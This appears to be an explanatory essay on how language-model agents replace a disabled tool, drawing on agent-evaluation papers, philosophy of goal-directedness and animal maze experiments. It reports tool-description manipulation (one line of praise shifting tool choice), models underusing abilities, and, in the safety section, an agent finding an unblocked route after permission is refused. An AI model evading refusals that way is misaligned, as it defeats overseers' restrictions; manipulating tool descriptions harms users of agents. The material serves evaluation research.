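# How agents replace a disabled tool or subgoal with another that serves the same end

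## Ends, means and functional equivalence

Means substitution is the replacement of one way of reaching a result with another. People do it constantly, as when a cook who cannot find the whisk beats the eggs with a fork. Researchers who study artificial agents bring it about on purpose by removing the tool, library or data source that an agent would normally use and recording what the agent does next. They reason that an agent with only a habit of calling one tool would be stuck without it. How much such a test can reveal depends on which tool the tester removes and what the tester counts as "the same result".

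### Agents and tool calls

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue the text it is given. By itself it produces only text. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *BiasBusters* that it cannot query a database or fetch live information, and that its knowledge stops where its training stopped. A language-model agent is a model joined to software that carries out some of what the model writes. The model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. The software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there until it gives a final answer.

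In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software, a server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for the inputs it accepts (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The specification gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, which takes a location. Calling it with "New York" returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions, plus a flag marking that no error occurred. The model does not see the code behind the tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that the common protocols all show the model only a tool's name, description and arguments, so it has to choose among tools based on these short texts.

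A tester can disable a tool by removing it from the agent's list before the run begins, or by leaving it on the list and making every call to it fail. In the first case, the agent has no sign that anything is missing, because nothing in the list marks the gap and an ordinary run starts without memory of earlier ones. Only the tester, who has seen other runs, knows that the agent replaced one tool with another. In the second case, the agent gets an error in the middle of its work.

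If a tester removes a tool partway through a run and the agent calls it anyway, the model may not see the resulting error. Model Context Protocol classes this as a protocol error ("Unknown tool"), which is separate from the error a working tool returns when it cannot do its job. Client software should pass a tool's own errors to the model, but passing on protocol errors is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to one of the standard's software kits, says the model never sees protocol errors. A tester who removes a tool mid-run therefore has to check that the model receives the error.

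### The vocabulary, with one example

Suppose a user asks an agent for a share price in euros, and the agent has a tool, `get_price_eur`, that takes a company's ticker symbol and returns the price. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar request as a sample task, in which the user is thinking of investing in Apple and has an account that settles in euros.

The *end* is the state or result the agent is trying to bring about, here that the user has a correct euro price. A *means* is a tool call, an action or a sequence of actions that can bring about the end. A *subgoal* is an intermediate result that the agent pursues because it helps to reach the end, such as the ticker symbol, which the agent looks up only because the price tool needs it. The *preferred means* is the one the agent uses when nothing is disabled, or the one it tries first. "Preferred" describes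 the agent's behavior and doesn't imply liking.

*Disabling* a means makes it unusable for the rest of the task. *Substitution* occurs when an agent loses its preferred means and reaches the original end by a functionally equivalent means. If an agent's tool for finding a price in euros is disabled and it reports the price in dollars instead, the answer may still be helpful, but this is not substitution because the agent has changed the end.

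### When two means are equivalent

Two means are functionally equivalent when they produce the same required result from the same situation, within the limits the task sets. The *equivalence class* C(E, S, L) is the set of all means that bring about end E from situation S within limits L. Changing E, S or L may change the class. When designing tests, it is useful to know that making the end or the limits stricter can remove members from the class but can never add any, because any means that meets the stricter requirement also meets the looser one.

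In a loose version of the share-price task, the user wants today's price to within one per cent and does not care where it comes from. A second price tool will do, and so will a dollar price converted to euros with an exchange rate. At 250 dollars a share and 0.88 euros to the dollar, the answer is 220 euros. If the exchange rate is outdated and off by half a per cent, the answer is off by about 1.10 euros, which is within the 2.20 euro tolerance. A figure from a web page will also do if the page shows the right share, the right currency and today's date.

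The remembered figure differs from the others because it does not come from the present situation. A model may well have seen Apple's share price many times in training, and the number it recalls might even be right, but it would recall the same number whatever the market had done since. In their prompt, Zhu and colleagues forbid agents to replace a tool result with internal knowledge. Without a rule like this, a tester could mistake a lucky guess for a substitution.

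The end could also be different. The user might want the price at this minute, or a figure that an auditor can trace to its source.

| In place of `get_price_eur` | Today's price, within 1% | The price at this minute | A figure an auditor can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second price tool | Equivalent | Equivalent if its data are live | Equivalent if it returns a source and a time |
| Dollar price and exchange rate | Equivalent | Equivalent only if both figures are live | Equivalent if the agent records both figures and their sources |
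| Figure from a web page | Equivalent if the page carries today's date | Doubtful, since a page can lag without showing it | Equivalent only if the agent keeps a dated copy |
| Remembered figure | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | Not equivalent |

Different stricter ends rule out different substitutes. Converting from a dollar price is risky when the result must be current to the minute, because both the dollar price and the exchange rate can be out of date, but it suits an auditor because anyone can redo the multiplication. A live price tool that returns only a number works better when timing matters but is harder to audit. Substitutes therefore have no general ranking, and a tester who calls two tools interchangeable should say for what purpose.

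*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds alternative tools to a simulated shop that reach the shop's data by another path. One of them retrieves a summary of all a customer's orders instead of the details of a single order. The two tools are equivalent for a given task only if the summary contains the field the task needs. The prompt that Chen and colleagues supply with their fallback map instructs the agent to check, after switching, that the new data include every required field.

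Whether two tools are equivalent also depends on the situation. A price feed with a fifteen-minute delay gives the same number as a live one while the market is closed, but may not during trading hours. Two price tools that draw on the same data feed are equivalent on an ordinary day, but both are useless when the feed goes down. A failed call can also change the situation. Reading a price twice does no harm, but if the task were to *buy* a share, and the first call had gone through before returning an error, a substitute tool would buy a second one. Chen and colleagues set this problem aside by stipulating that a blocked call never executes, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

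The usual limits concern cost, accuracy, side effects and permission. A second price tool may charge for each call. A broker's tool may reveal a price only after opening a provisional order, a side effect the user did not ask for. Permission is the limit most easily overlooked, because it can depend on why the first tool stopped working. If `get_price_eur` fails because its supplier has gone out of business, any other source will serve. If it fails because this user has no right to see the data, getting the same data through a colleague's login would break the permission limit, so that route falls outside the class of functional equivalents.

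### Four kinds of replacement

The simplest replacement is another tool of the same kind, as when the agent swaps one price tool for another and keeps the rest of its plan. A *composed substitute* is several steps that together do what one disabled tool did. For example, the agent might fetch a dollar price and an exchange rate, then multiply them. This is harder for the agent because no single available tool returns the missing result.

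Sometimes the agent has to use something available in an unfamiliar way. Suppose both price tools and the exchange rate are gone, but a portfolio tool still reports that the user's 40 Apple shares are worth 8,800 euros. Dividing gives 220 euros a share. This substitute is partly composed, because it requires division, but the harder part is recognizing that a tool described only as reporting the value of a holding can also supply prices. What counts as unfamiliar depends on the agent. Reading a price off a web page may be routine for one agent and new to another.

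The remaining kind of substitution replaces a subgoal. Suppose the ticker lookup is disabled but the price tool still works. If the price tool also accepts an ISIN, the twelve-character code that identifies a security internationally, the agent can look for the ISIN instead of the ticker. This changes the intermediate result, whereas a composed substitute produces the original one in more steps.

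Look-alikes and stored fallbacks both resemble these replacements. A *look-alike* is a tool whose name or description resembles the disabled tool's but which does not serve the end, such as a tool called `get_price_history_eur` whose data stops at last month's close. A *stored fallback* is a second choice that the agent learned in advance and uses when the first fails, without working back from the end. For example, if the agent's instructions include "when `get_price_eur` fails, call `backup_price`", the agent can get the user the right price just by following that instruction.

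### Disabled, briefly down, or quietly wrong

Only some failures call for a replacement. If the price tool is merely overloaded, it makes sense for the agent to keep the same means and try again. Zhu and colleagues distinguish temporary from permanent faults by the error message they return. A temporary fault affects only the first call and comes with a message such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" or "Too Many Requests". A permanent fault lasts for the whole task and comes with one such as "Tool Permanently Removed" or "Account Quota Exhausted".

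Error messages can be ambiguous, both in real systems and in tests. Zhu and colleagues use the web error code 403, "Forbidden", to mark a permanent loss. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, it can also mark a temporary failure, drawn at random for a single call, so the next call may succeed. An agent cannot always tell from one error whether the failure is permanent, so retrying once before switching tools does not suggest poor reasoning, though retrying ten times may.

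The distinction also helps testers score agents fairly. Chen and colleagues note that when failures come and go at random, an agent that blindly repeats itself can look robust because the fault happened to clear, and a reasonable move can score poorly because it didn't. They therefore decide in advance whether an episode leaves the original path open, requires a switch, or has no path left.

A tool that returns a well-formed but false answer is worse for the agent than one that returns an error, because nothing prompts the agent to look for another means. Zhu and colleagues use false answers that common sense can detect, such as a negative price or data about the wrong city. Chen and colleagues use false values that are only 10 to 25 per cent off. A price of 187 euros instead of 220 looks plausible, and the agent can catch the error only by consulting a second source. If the agent passes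 on the false price, it has failed to notice a fault, and the tester does not learn whether it could have replaced the tool had it known.

### Why the preferred means must be measured

Disabling a tool tests whether an agent can find a substitute only if the agent would otherwise have used that tool. Suppose a tester disables the second price tool, but the agent was already going to call `get_price_eur`. It does so and answers correctly, and the run is recorded as a success with a tool disabled. That label is misleading because the agent never tried to use the disabled tool.

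Guessing which tool an agent will use is unreliable. Blankenstein and colleagues assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools and gave seven models 100 requests for each group, repeating every request five times so that each tool headed the list once. For a group of K tools, with Pᵢ the share of runs in which the model picks tool i, they measured the distance from an even spread as

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|.

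A model that spread its choices evenly would score 0, and one that always chose the same tool out of five would score 0.8. The seven models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37, but the results varied by task. For geocoding, which turns addresses into coordinates, the models mostly chose the same tool, while for identifying languages some spread their choices much more evenly. The models did not all favour the same tools, so a preference measured in one model may not hold for another.

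Some apparent preferences for a tool are due to its position in the list. When Faghih and colleagues offered GPT-4.1 two identical tools, it correctly used the one listed first in 80.2 per cent of cases and the other in 13.6 per cent. Adding a sentence to one tool's description that called it the most effective for its purpose led to its being used more than seven times as often as the identical tool without that sentence. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have weaker or different biases. Either way, a tester who has identified an agent's preferred tool has to keep the same list order and descriptions when blocking that tool.

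One remedy is to run the task repeatedly with nothing disabled, see what the agent uses, and disable that. Another, used by Zhu and colleagues, is to apply the fault to whichever of the alternative tools the agent calls first and leave the others working, so the block affects any agent that uses one of them. Chen and colleagues instead block one of the equivalent paths at random and describe the resulting episodes as requiring a switch, but a switch is required only when the agent was about to take the blocked path. With two paths, a random block misses that path half the time, however strong the agent's preference, and success in those episodes is not evidence of substitution.

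Even when an agent measurably prefers a tool, that tool may not be able to do the job. In provisional results from a preregistered experiment on two small OpenAI models, *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that praise in a tool's description sometimes led the models to choose tools whose numeric limit was too small for the task.

An agent's first choice may be a tool that does not serve the end and so falls outside the equivalence class. If the agent loses that tool and turns to one that works, it has corrected a mistake rather than substituted an equivalent. A tester should therefore confirm that the preferred tool serves the end before disabling it.

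## What a successful substitution does and does not show

An agent that loses `get_price_eur` and still delivers the right price in euros may well have been pursuing the price all along, using the tool as one way to get it, but the run doesn't directly show this.

### The argument and its weak points

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. After a tester disables the preferred means, the agent brings about the same end by other means.
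2. The agent takes up the other means because of what they achieve.
3. So something in the agent specifies the end separately from the old means.

A tester can establish the first premise by observation, measuring which tool the agent prefers and checking that the replacement is functionally equivalent. The second premise is an explanation, and others are possible. The agent may have picked the new tool because it came next in the list, or because an instruction named it.

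A successful substitution does not by itself show that anything in the agent specifies the end, because what a means achieves can explain its use without this. For example, a building with a second staircase still lets people out when the first is on fire. The architect added the second staircase for that purpose, but nothing in the building represents escape.

William James gave a version of the argument in the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never travel around it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall is built between them, he climbs it or finds another way. Romeo changes his path to reach the same end, whereas the filings' path is fixed and they reach the magnet only if nothing blocks it. James took the choice of means to a future end as the mark of a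 mind. That is a larger claim than the conclusion above, which could be true of a system with no mental life.

James also described a substitution experiment. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would only have swung the stump through the air, just as pulling the trigger for the empty barrel of a double-barreled gun does not fire the other barrel. James left open whether they were right. Their conclusion may not follow, because a spinal cord with a stored fallback, wired to move the left leg whenever the right one fails, would produce the same wiping.

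### Goal-directedness without minds

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directed behavior without mentioning minds. Tugby explains in *Teleology* that their accounts rest on two properties. A system is *plastic* if it can reach its goal by different causal paths or from different starting conditions. It is *persistent* if it switches to another path when something blocks the one it is on. An agent that starts a task without its usual tool and still finishes shows plasticity, and one that meets an error halfway and changes course shows persistence.

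Nagel made the idea more exact. Suppose a system is in some goal state G, and the conditions of its several parts together determine whether it stays there. One part then changes in a way that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is goal-directed if the other parts compensate, keeping it in G or moving it back toward G. Braithwaite and Nagel both held that goal-directedness is a matter of degree, since one system may compensate for many kinds of disturbance and another for few. By this measure, an agent that can cope with losing any one of five tools is more persistent than one that can cope with losing only a particular one of them.

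A ball in a bowl seems to meet this standard, since it rolls back to the bottom when pushed. So does a pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind, but few people would call either one goal-directed. One could accept that both are, to a very small degree. Nagel instead added the condition that the relevant variables must be independent of one another. The ball fails this condition because the laws of motion fix both its displacement and the force that restores it. A steam engine with a governor, a device that controls the steam supply to keep the speed steady, meets the condition because the engine's speed and the position of the governor's arms are independent until someone connects them. Other theorists required negative feedback, in which a system uses information about its own output to limit that output, as a thermostat does.

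These repairs may give a better definition of goal-directed behavior, but they do not establish what is inside the agent. Tugby notes that Nagel deliberately left the compensating mechanism out of his definition. A system can be plastic and persistent to any degree without anything inside it representing the end.

### Agents as systems that would have acted differently

According to the second premise, the agent acts *because of* what its action achieves. A testable consequence is that the agent would act differently if its action achieved something else. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price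 to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In their main example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30.

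An experimenter can make left the better choice in two ways. One is to move the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten. The other is to leave the cheese alone and make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time. In both cases, going left succeeds with probability 0.70, and a mouse that knows this and wants cheese should switch. Disabling a tool is like changing the ice, because the end stays where it was but an action stops leading to it.

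The mouse has to know about the change for the test to be informative. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on its policy from those made afterward. The agent can adapt only to the first kind. If an agent calls a disabled tool without having had a chance to learn that it is disabled, the call doesn't show whether the agent would otherwise have switched to another tool.

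A thermostat alone does not meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching the cooler on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They take the same view of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because training adapts the policy to its environment but the policy is fixed once training stops.

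A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are usually frozen while it works on a task. Its next action may still change if someone tells it in plain words that a tool has stopped working. We therefore have to test whether the model adapts, because we can't tell from the frozen weights alone.

A thermostat has a dial that sets its end, a temperature, separately from the heater. Turning the dial changes the target temperature while the heater stays the same, but the thermostat cannot replace the heater with anything else. So a system can have a separately specified end without being able to substitute one means for another, and the reverse is also possible.

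### Two routes to one goal

Suppose an agent stands at a fork where two routes lead to a goal, G. Route A goes through states A1 and A2, and route B goes through B1 and B2. Reaching G earns a reward of 10, but passing through B1 incurs a penalty of 2, so route A is worth 10 and route B is worth 8. The agent explored both routes in training and prefers A. Once it sets off, it cannot return to the fork.

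*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews three ways an agent might use what it has learned. In the simplest, the agent stores a value for each action. At the fork, it has stored 10 for A and 8 for B, so it picks A. It cannot tell from the 10 that the reward comes from G or that the path there passes through A2.

In the second method, the agent keeps a *successor representation*, which splits the value into two parts:

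V = MR, or written out, V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′).

Here R(s′) is the reward in state s′, and M(s, s′) is the expected number of times the agent visits s′ after starting from s. (The example ignores discounting, which would give later visits less weight.) To compare two actions at the fork, the agent keeps a separate row of M for each action.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | G | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
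| Expected visits after choosing A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Expected visits after choosing B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Reward in each state | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 10 | |

The value of a choice is the sum of each number of visits multiplied by the reward in that column. For B, this is −2 + 10 = 8. R represents what the agent wants, and M represents where its actions take it.

The remaining method is search over a model. The agent stores which state follows which action, along with the rewards, and works through the possible routes each time it chooses. This takes more computation than looking up a number.

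We could now change the world in three ways, each time telling the agent about the change before it sets off but not letting it practice.

If A is blocked at its first step, the agent can't enter it. An agent with stored values takes the best remaining action, B (value 8), and reaches G. An agent that uses a successor representation does the same, as does one that searches.

Suppose A is blocked further along, between A1 and A2, so the agent can still enter it. The stored value of A is still 10, because that number doesn't represent the step from A1 to A2. An agent that relies on it enters A and gets stuck. An agent that uses the successor representation also gets stuck, because its row for A still predicts a visit to G and so still gives A a value of 10. Only the searching agent can delete the step from A1 to A2 from its model, find that A no longer leads to G, and take B.

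**The reward moved to B2.** Now G gives no reward and B2, which lies only on route B, gives 10. The agent with stored values still has 10 for A and 8 for B, so it takes A and gets nothing. The agent with a successor representation puts the new rewards into R and gets 0 for A and −2 + 10 = 8 for B. Both it and the searching agent take B without further learning.

| | Stored values | Successor representation | Search over a model |
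|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked at its first step | Takes B | Takes B | Takes B |
| A blocked further along | Gets stuck in A | Gets stuck in A | Takes B |
| Reward moved to B2 | Takes A, gets nothing | Takes B | Takes B |

The stored-value agent passes the simplest test of substitution with two numbers and no record of the end, so passing that test does not prove that an agent represents its end separately. The successor representation does keep a separate record of the rewards, but it still gets stuck when the block is further along the route. Failure to substitute therefore doesn't disprove a separate end. It may only show that the agent stores its knowledge of routes in a form that it cannot revise one step at a time. Researchers have made much the same changes in revaluation and detour experiments with animals and people.

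An agent with stored values will eventually make the substitution if it is allowed to keep learning. Suppose each failure moves a stored value halfway toward what the agent has just experienced. On its first run after the later block, the agent fails at A1, and the value of going on from A1 drops from 10 to 5. On the second run it enters A again, and the value of A at the fork moves halfway from 10 to 5, to 7.5. On the third run the agent takes B, because 7.5 is less than 8. A tester who looked only at the third run would see a flawless substitution. The learning process has adapted by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but the table of values would not have if it had been frozen.

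M also depends on the agent's habits. If route B had a side turning that the agent never took, M would predict no visits to it, and a reward placed there would add nothing to the value of B. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a successor representation's values after a change in reward are a good first guess, but the agent may still have to update its policy.

In tool tests, the position of the block matters. Removing a tool from the list before a run is like closing A at the fork when that tool is the agent's first step. Letting a tool fail halfway through may be no harder a test, because once the agent has received the error, it again chooses among the remaining actions, and stored preferences may be enough to make that choice. Telling the agent at the outset that a *later* step won't work is more revealing. For example, an agent that normally looks up Apple's ticker symbol and then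 calls the price tool could learn before it starts that every tool that takes a ticker is down. If it goes straight to the portfolio tool, which reports the euro value of the user's holding, it has taken the later loss into account. If it looks up the ticker first, it probably hasn't.

### Rival explanations for language models

When a tool is disabled, a language model could choose the right replacement without reasoning back from its goal. It might follow a stored fallback, pick a tool with a similar description, or reread the goal in the prompt at each step.

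The best way to tell these apart is to change the end while keeping the tools fixed. Suppose `get_price_eur` returns a live price with its source and time. It suits both a user who needs the price at this minute and a user who needs a figure that an auditor can trace. The tester disables it, leaving `quick_quote`, which returns a live euro price without its source or time, and a pair of tools that return a dollar price and an exchange rate, each updated once a day and given with its source and date. The first user now needs `quick_quote`, and the second needs the dated pair. The lost tool, the error message and the available replacements are the same in both runs, so an agent that reasons back from the end should switch replacements when the end changes.

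If an agent has a stored fallback, such as calling `quick_quote` whenever `get_price_eur` fails, it will use that fallback for the auditor as well. Sometimes the tester can see the fallback, as with the fallback map that Chen and colleagues put in their prompt. More often it would come from training, where the tester can't see it.

The fallback explanation could still hold if the agent had stored a different fallback for each end, but with six tools that might fail and ten ends, it would need sixty entries. A tester can also invent tools and ends that are unlikely to have occurred together in training. If the agent keeps choosing correctly in these new combinations, it must have some general way of getting from an end to a means, which is what the test was designed to detect.

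An agent that chooses by similarity might compare tool descriptions with the lost tool's description or with the user's request. If it picks the tool whose description is most like the lost tool's, it will again pick the same replacement for both users, so changing the end will reveal that it is only matching by similarity. If it compares descriptions with the request, this test can miss it. The auditor's request and the descriptions of the dated tools are both likely to contain the word "source", so an agent that only matched words would switch tools at the right moment and appear to have reasoned.

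To tell whether an agent matches words or checks function, the tester has to give an unsuitable tool a description whose wording fits the request. The description of `quick_quote` could read "Popular with auditors. Returns one number, without source or date." When the request mentions an auditor, an agent that matches words will tend to pick this tool, while an agent that checks what the tool returns will not. Both agents read the description, since they have little else to go on, but they base their choice on different parts of it. Word matching is a realistic possibility, given how far Faghih and colleagues could shift a model's choice with one sentence of praise.

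In an ordinary agent, the software sends the model the whole conversation at every step, including the user's request. The model can therefore choose each tool afresh by reading what the user wants, and need not carry a goal from one step to the next. Changing the request does not rule out this explanation of a successful substitution, because the model will read the new request at the next step.

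It isn't obvious that this should count against the agent, since there is an end separate from the means, and the model uses it to choose. But the end is written in the prompt, so "something in the agent" specifies it only if the prompt is part of the agent. The test would then show that the model can use an end someone has given it, which is less than showing that it has one of its own.

A tester can find out how much the model relies on the prompt by comparing runs in which the request appears only at the start with runs in which the software repeats it after every error. If the agent substitutes well only with the repetition, it depends on being reminded. Substitution toward an end that no text states would be stronger evidence. For example, a user who asks for Apple's share price doesn't mention a ticker symbol. If an agent loses its ticker lookup tool and finds the symbol on a web page,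 it has replaced the means to a subgoal that it worked out for itself, provided that neither the tool's error message nor the model's earlier notes stated the subgoal. An end that came from training and appears nowhere in the prompt would be an even clearer case. Testers can also look for such an end by probing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes its input.

### Separating ability from effort

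An agent might also fail to find a substitute for a reason that has little to do with its goal. If it loses its price tool and reports that the price is unavailable, it may be unable to convert currencies, or it may be able to but not have bothered.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a way to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

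GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

Each term is an average over many runs. A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if those abilities are poor, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

The difficulty is finding out how well a model would perform if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues do this by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by a random amount, typically about 10 per cent of the height. In a separate test, they ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this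 size and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights.

With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. Suppose a model's errors on the separate measuring task are small enough to allow an average tower of 16.8 centimetres, but its actual towers average 16.2. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. The model measured less well when measuring was a step toward building a tower than when it was the whole task.

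Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most of them did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably take more measurements, and continued without them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement of towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement. The length of the text the models had to track did not explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The study left out models that reason at length before answering, because they tended to invent the environment's responses. All the tested models are now old,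 so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

The same control applies to substitution. Suppose an agent, tested on each step alone, fetches the correct dollar price 95 per cent of the time and the correct exchange rate 95 per cent of the time, and multiplies correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it should complete all three steps in about 89 per cent of runs. If it does so in only 40 per cent once its euro price tool is disabled, and random tool calls would almost never succeed, its score is about 0.45. Lack of skill at the separate steps cannot explain the gap between 89 and 40 per cent.

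The agent might still not see that the steps fit together. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the model understands how the parts combine. In their logs the models nearly always did, although on several tasks they needed prompting to consider that their first arrangement might not be the best. A tester could ask the agent in a separate run how to find a euro price without a euro price tool. If it describes the conversion there but does not attempt it when the tool fails, lack of understanding is not the problem.

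A competing end may also get in the way. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, but its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish promptly. Either aim could lead it to give up on a longer route.

The control helps us interpret failures but does little to help us interpret successes. An agent that runs through a perfect list of stored fallbacks would score 1, because it does everything it can do. The score measures how fully an agent uses its abilities toward a stated end, not whether or how the agent represents that end. Finding that out still requires varying the end.

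Everitt and colleagues also tried a more direct measure. They had the model build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a certain height, and recorded whether it started again. Except for the Gemini models, the models ranked in the same order on this test as on the main tasks. Rebuilding takes persistence in the everyday sense, but the model can do it by repeating the same actions, so it is closer to retrying a tool than to replacing one.

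### Can anyone say what the end is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property of a system that can be measured. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well the system fits the formal model a researcher has chosen.

Some of their objections concern degenerate cases. If a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as optimal search. They raise this against an earlier measure, which scores how well a system's behavior can be predicted by assuming that it is optimizing something, and they grant that the approach of Everitt and colleagues could in theory avoid such problems. In the formula above, the denominator is zero when there is no cheese, because a mouse using its full abilities does no better than chance. The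 score is then undefined, which seems right.

Their objection about *granularity* is harder to answer. Any behavior fits many descriptions of the goal, some more specific than others, and there may be no principled way to pick one. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and it may or may not still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later. Similarly, an agent that replaces `get_price_eur` with a currency conversion may be after a correct euro price, any figure that the user will accept, or any number that fills the gap in its answer.

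A successful substitution can fit several descriptions of the agent's end, but a tester can narrow them down by offering replacements that serve one of these ends and not another. If an agent passes over an easy tool that returns a plausible but outdated price, and instead converts a current price from another currency, it is hard to argue that the agent wants any number that fills the gap. Each such test rules out some descriptions, though no number of tests will leave exactly one. It is therefore safer to say that the agent's choices depend on whether a means delivers today's price in euros than to say that the agent wants today's price in euros.

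Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not remove the difficulty, because different systems may pursue the same goal with quite different internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights alone which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, since the networks were simple and linear and the result may reflect the kind of classifier used, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge. It does show that two systems can do different things without the difference being easy to find in their weights.

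Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that an end need not be wholly inside the agent. A mouse may learn to search for something yellow, and its environment makes this a search for cheese. The end restated in the prompt is also partly outside the agent. If they are right, the conclusion of the original argument is too strong in requiring something *in the agent*, and it would be better to ask what the agent's choices depend on, wherever that is written down. They still accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as researchers are open about their assumptions and keep to settings where these are reasonable. A tester who fixes the end, the situation and the limits beforehand partly meets that condition.

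### Why it matters for safety

Refusing an agent permission to use a tool also disables that tool, so an agent that keeps pursuing its goal after a tool breaks may also keep pursuing it after being refused permission. Everitt and colleagues note that an AI system must be excessively goal-directed to use unethical or unsafe means toward a longer-term goal, and that many ethical principles require an agent to pursue its goals only up to a point.

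The difference between the explanations matters when someone tries to restrict the agent. If the agent has only a stored list of fallbacks, blocking everything on the list will stop it. If it works backward from its goal, it may find a route that nobody thought to block, and the restriction will hold only if the agent treats what it is permitted to do as one of the limits on the task.

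## Experiments with animals and people

By the 1930s, psychologists were arguing, mostly about rats in mazes, over whether an animal works back from its goal or runs through stored habits. The idea of taking away a tool to see what an agent does next goes back to their experiments.

### New movements and blocked routes

Many early researchers believed that a rat learns a maze as a chain of movements, each setting off the next. *The Analysis of Maze Learning* (Maier, 1935) describes an experimenter who changed the sawdust on the maze floor, moved the light above it, and tested rats that were blind or had no whiskers. None of this made much difference, so the experimenter concluded that the rats relied on touch and on the feel of their own movements. In 1908, Harvey Carr and John Watson shortened alleys that their rats already knew, and the rats ran into the walls.

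In 1930, D. A. Macfarlane tested whether rats learn a maze only as a chain of leg movements. Some of his rats learned to swim through a flooded maze to reach food, and he then put in a floor just under the surface so that they had to wade. Others learned by wading and then had to swim. If the rats knew only the movements, they should have had to learn the maze again. The change briefly disturbed them, but they still took the correct turns.

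This result rules out a fixed chain of muscle movements, but it doesn't show that the rats remembered the food. They followed the same route as before, so a rat that had learned only "left at the first junction, right at the second" would also have passed. The closest software equivalent is switching to a tool that does the same job but takes its inputs in a different format.

In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik trained rats in a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to food. The rats learned to take the short path, and they switched to the medium one when the experimenters blocked the short path near its start. The short and medium paths shared a final stretch before the food. In the critical test, the experimenters blocked that stretch, which closed both paths. The rats ran down the short path, met the block and returned to the fork, where most of them skipped the medium path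 and took the long one.

Suppose a rat had stored values of 10, 8 and 5 for the three paths, and hitting the block cut the first value to 0. The rat would then take the medium path, which has the highest remaining value, and hit the same block again. To choose correctly, it has to use the fact that the two shorter paths share the blocked stretch. Closing the preferred path at its entrance would be a weaker test, because the rat's stored second choice would also be the correct one.

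Tolman and Honzik thought they had proved that rats have insight. Dewsbury (2000), in *Comparative cognition in the 1930s*, lists three studies from the next seven years that questioned whether the result required insight. One was by Z. Y. Kuo, a student of Tolman's, who called words like "insight" and "reasoning" "lazy substitutes for a more careful laboratory analysis". A possible simpler explanation is that a rat at the block could see that the medium path led to the same place, since the maze was elevated and had no walls.

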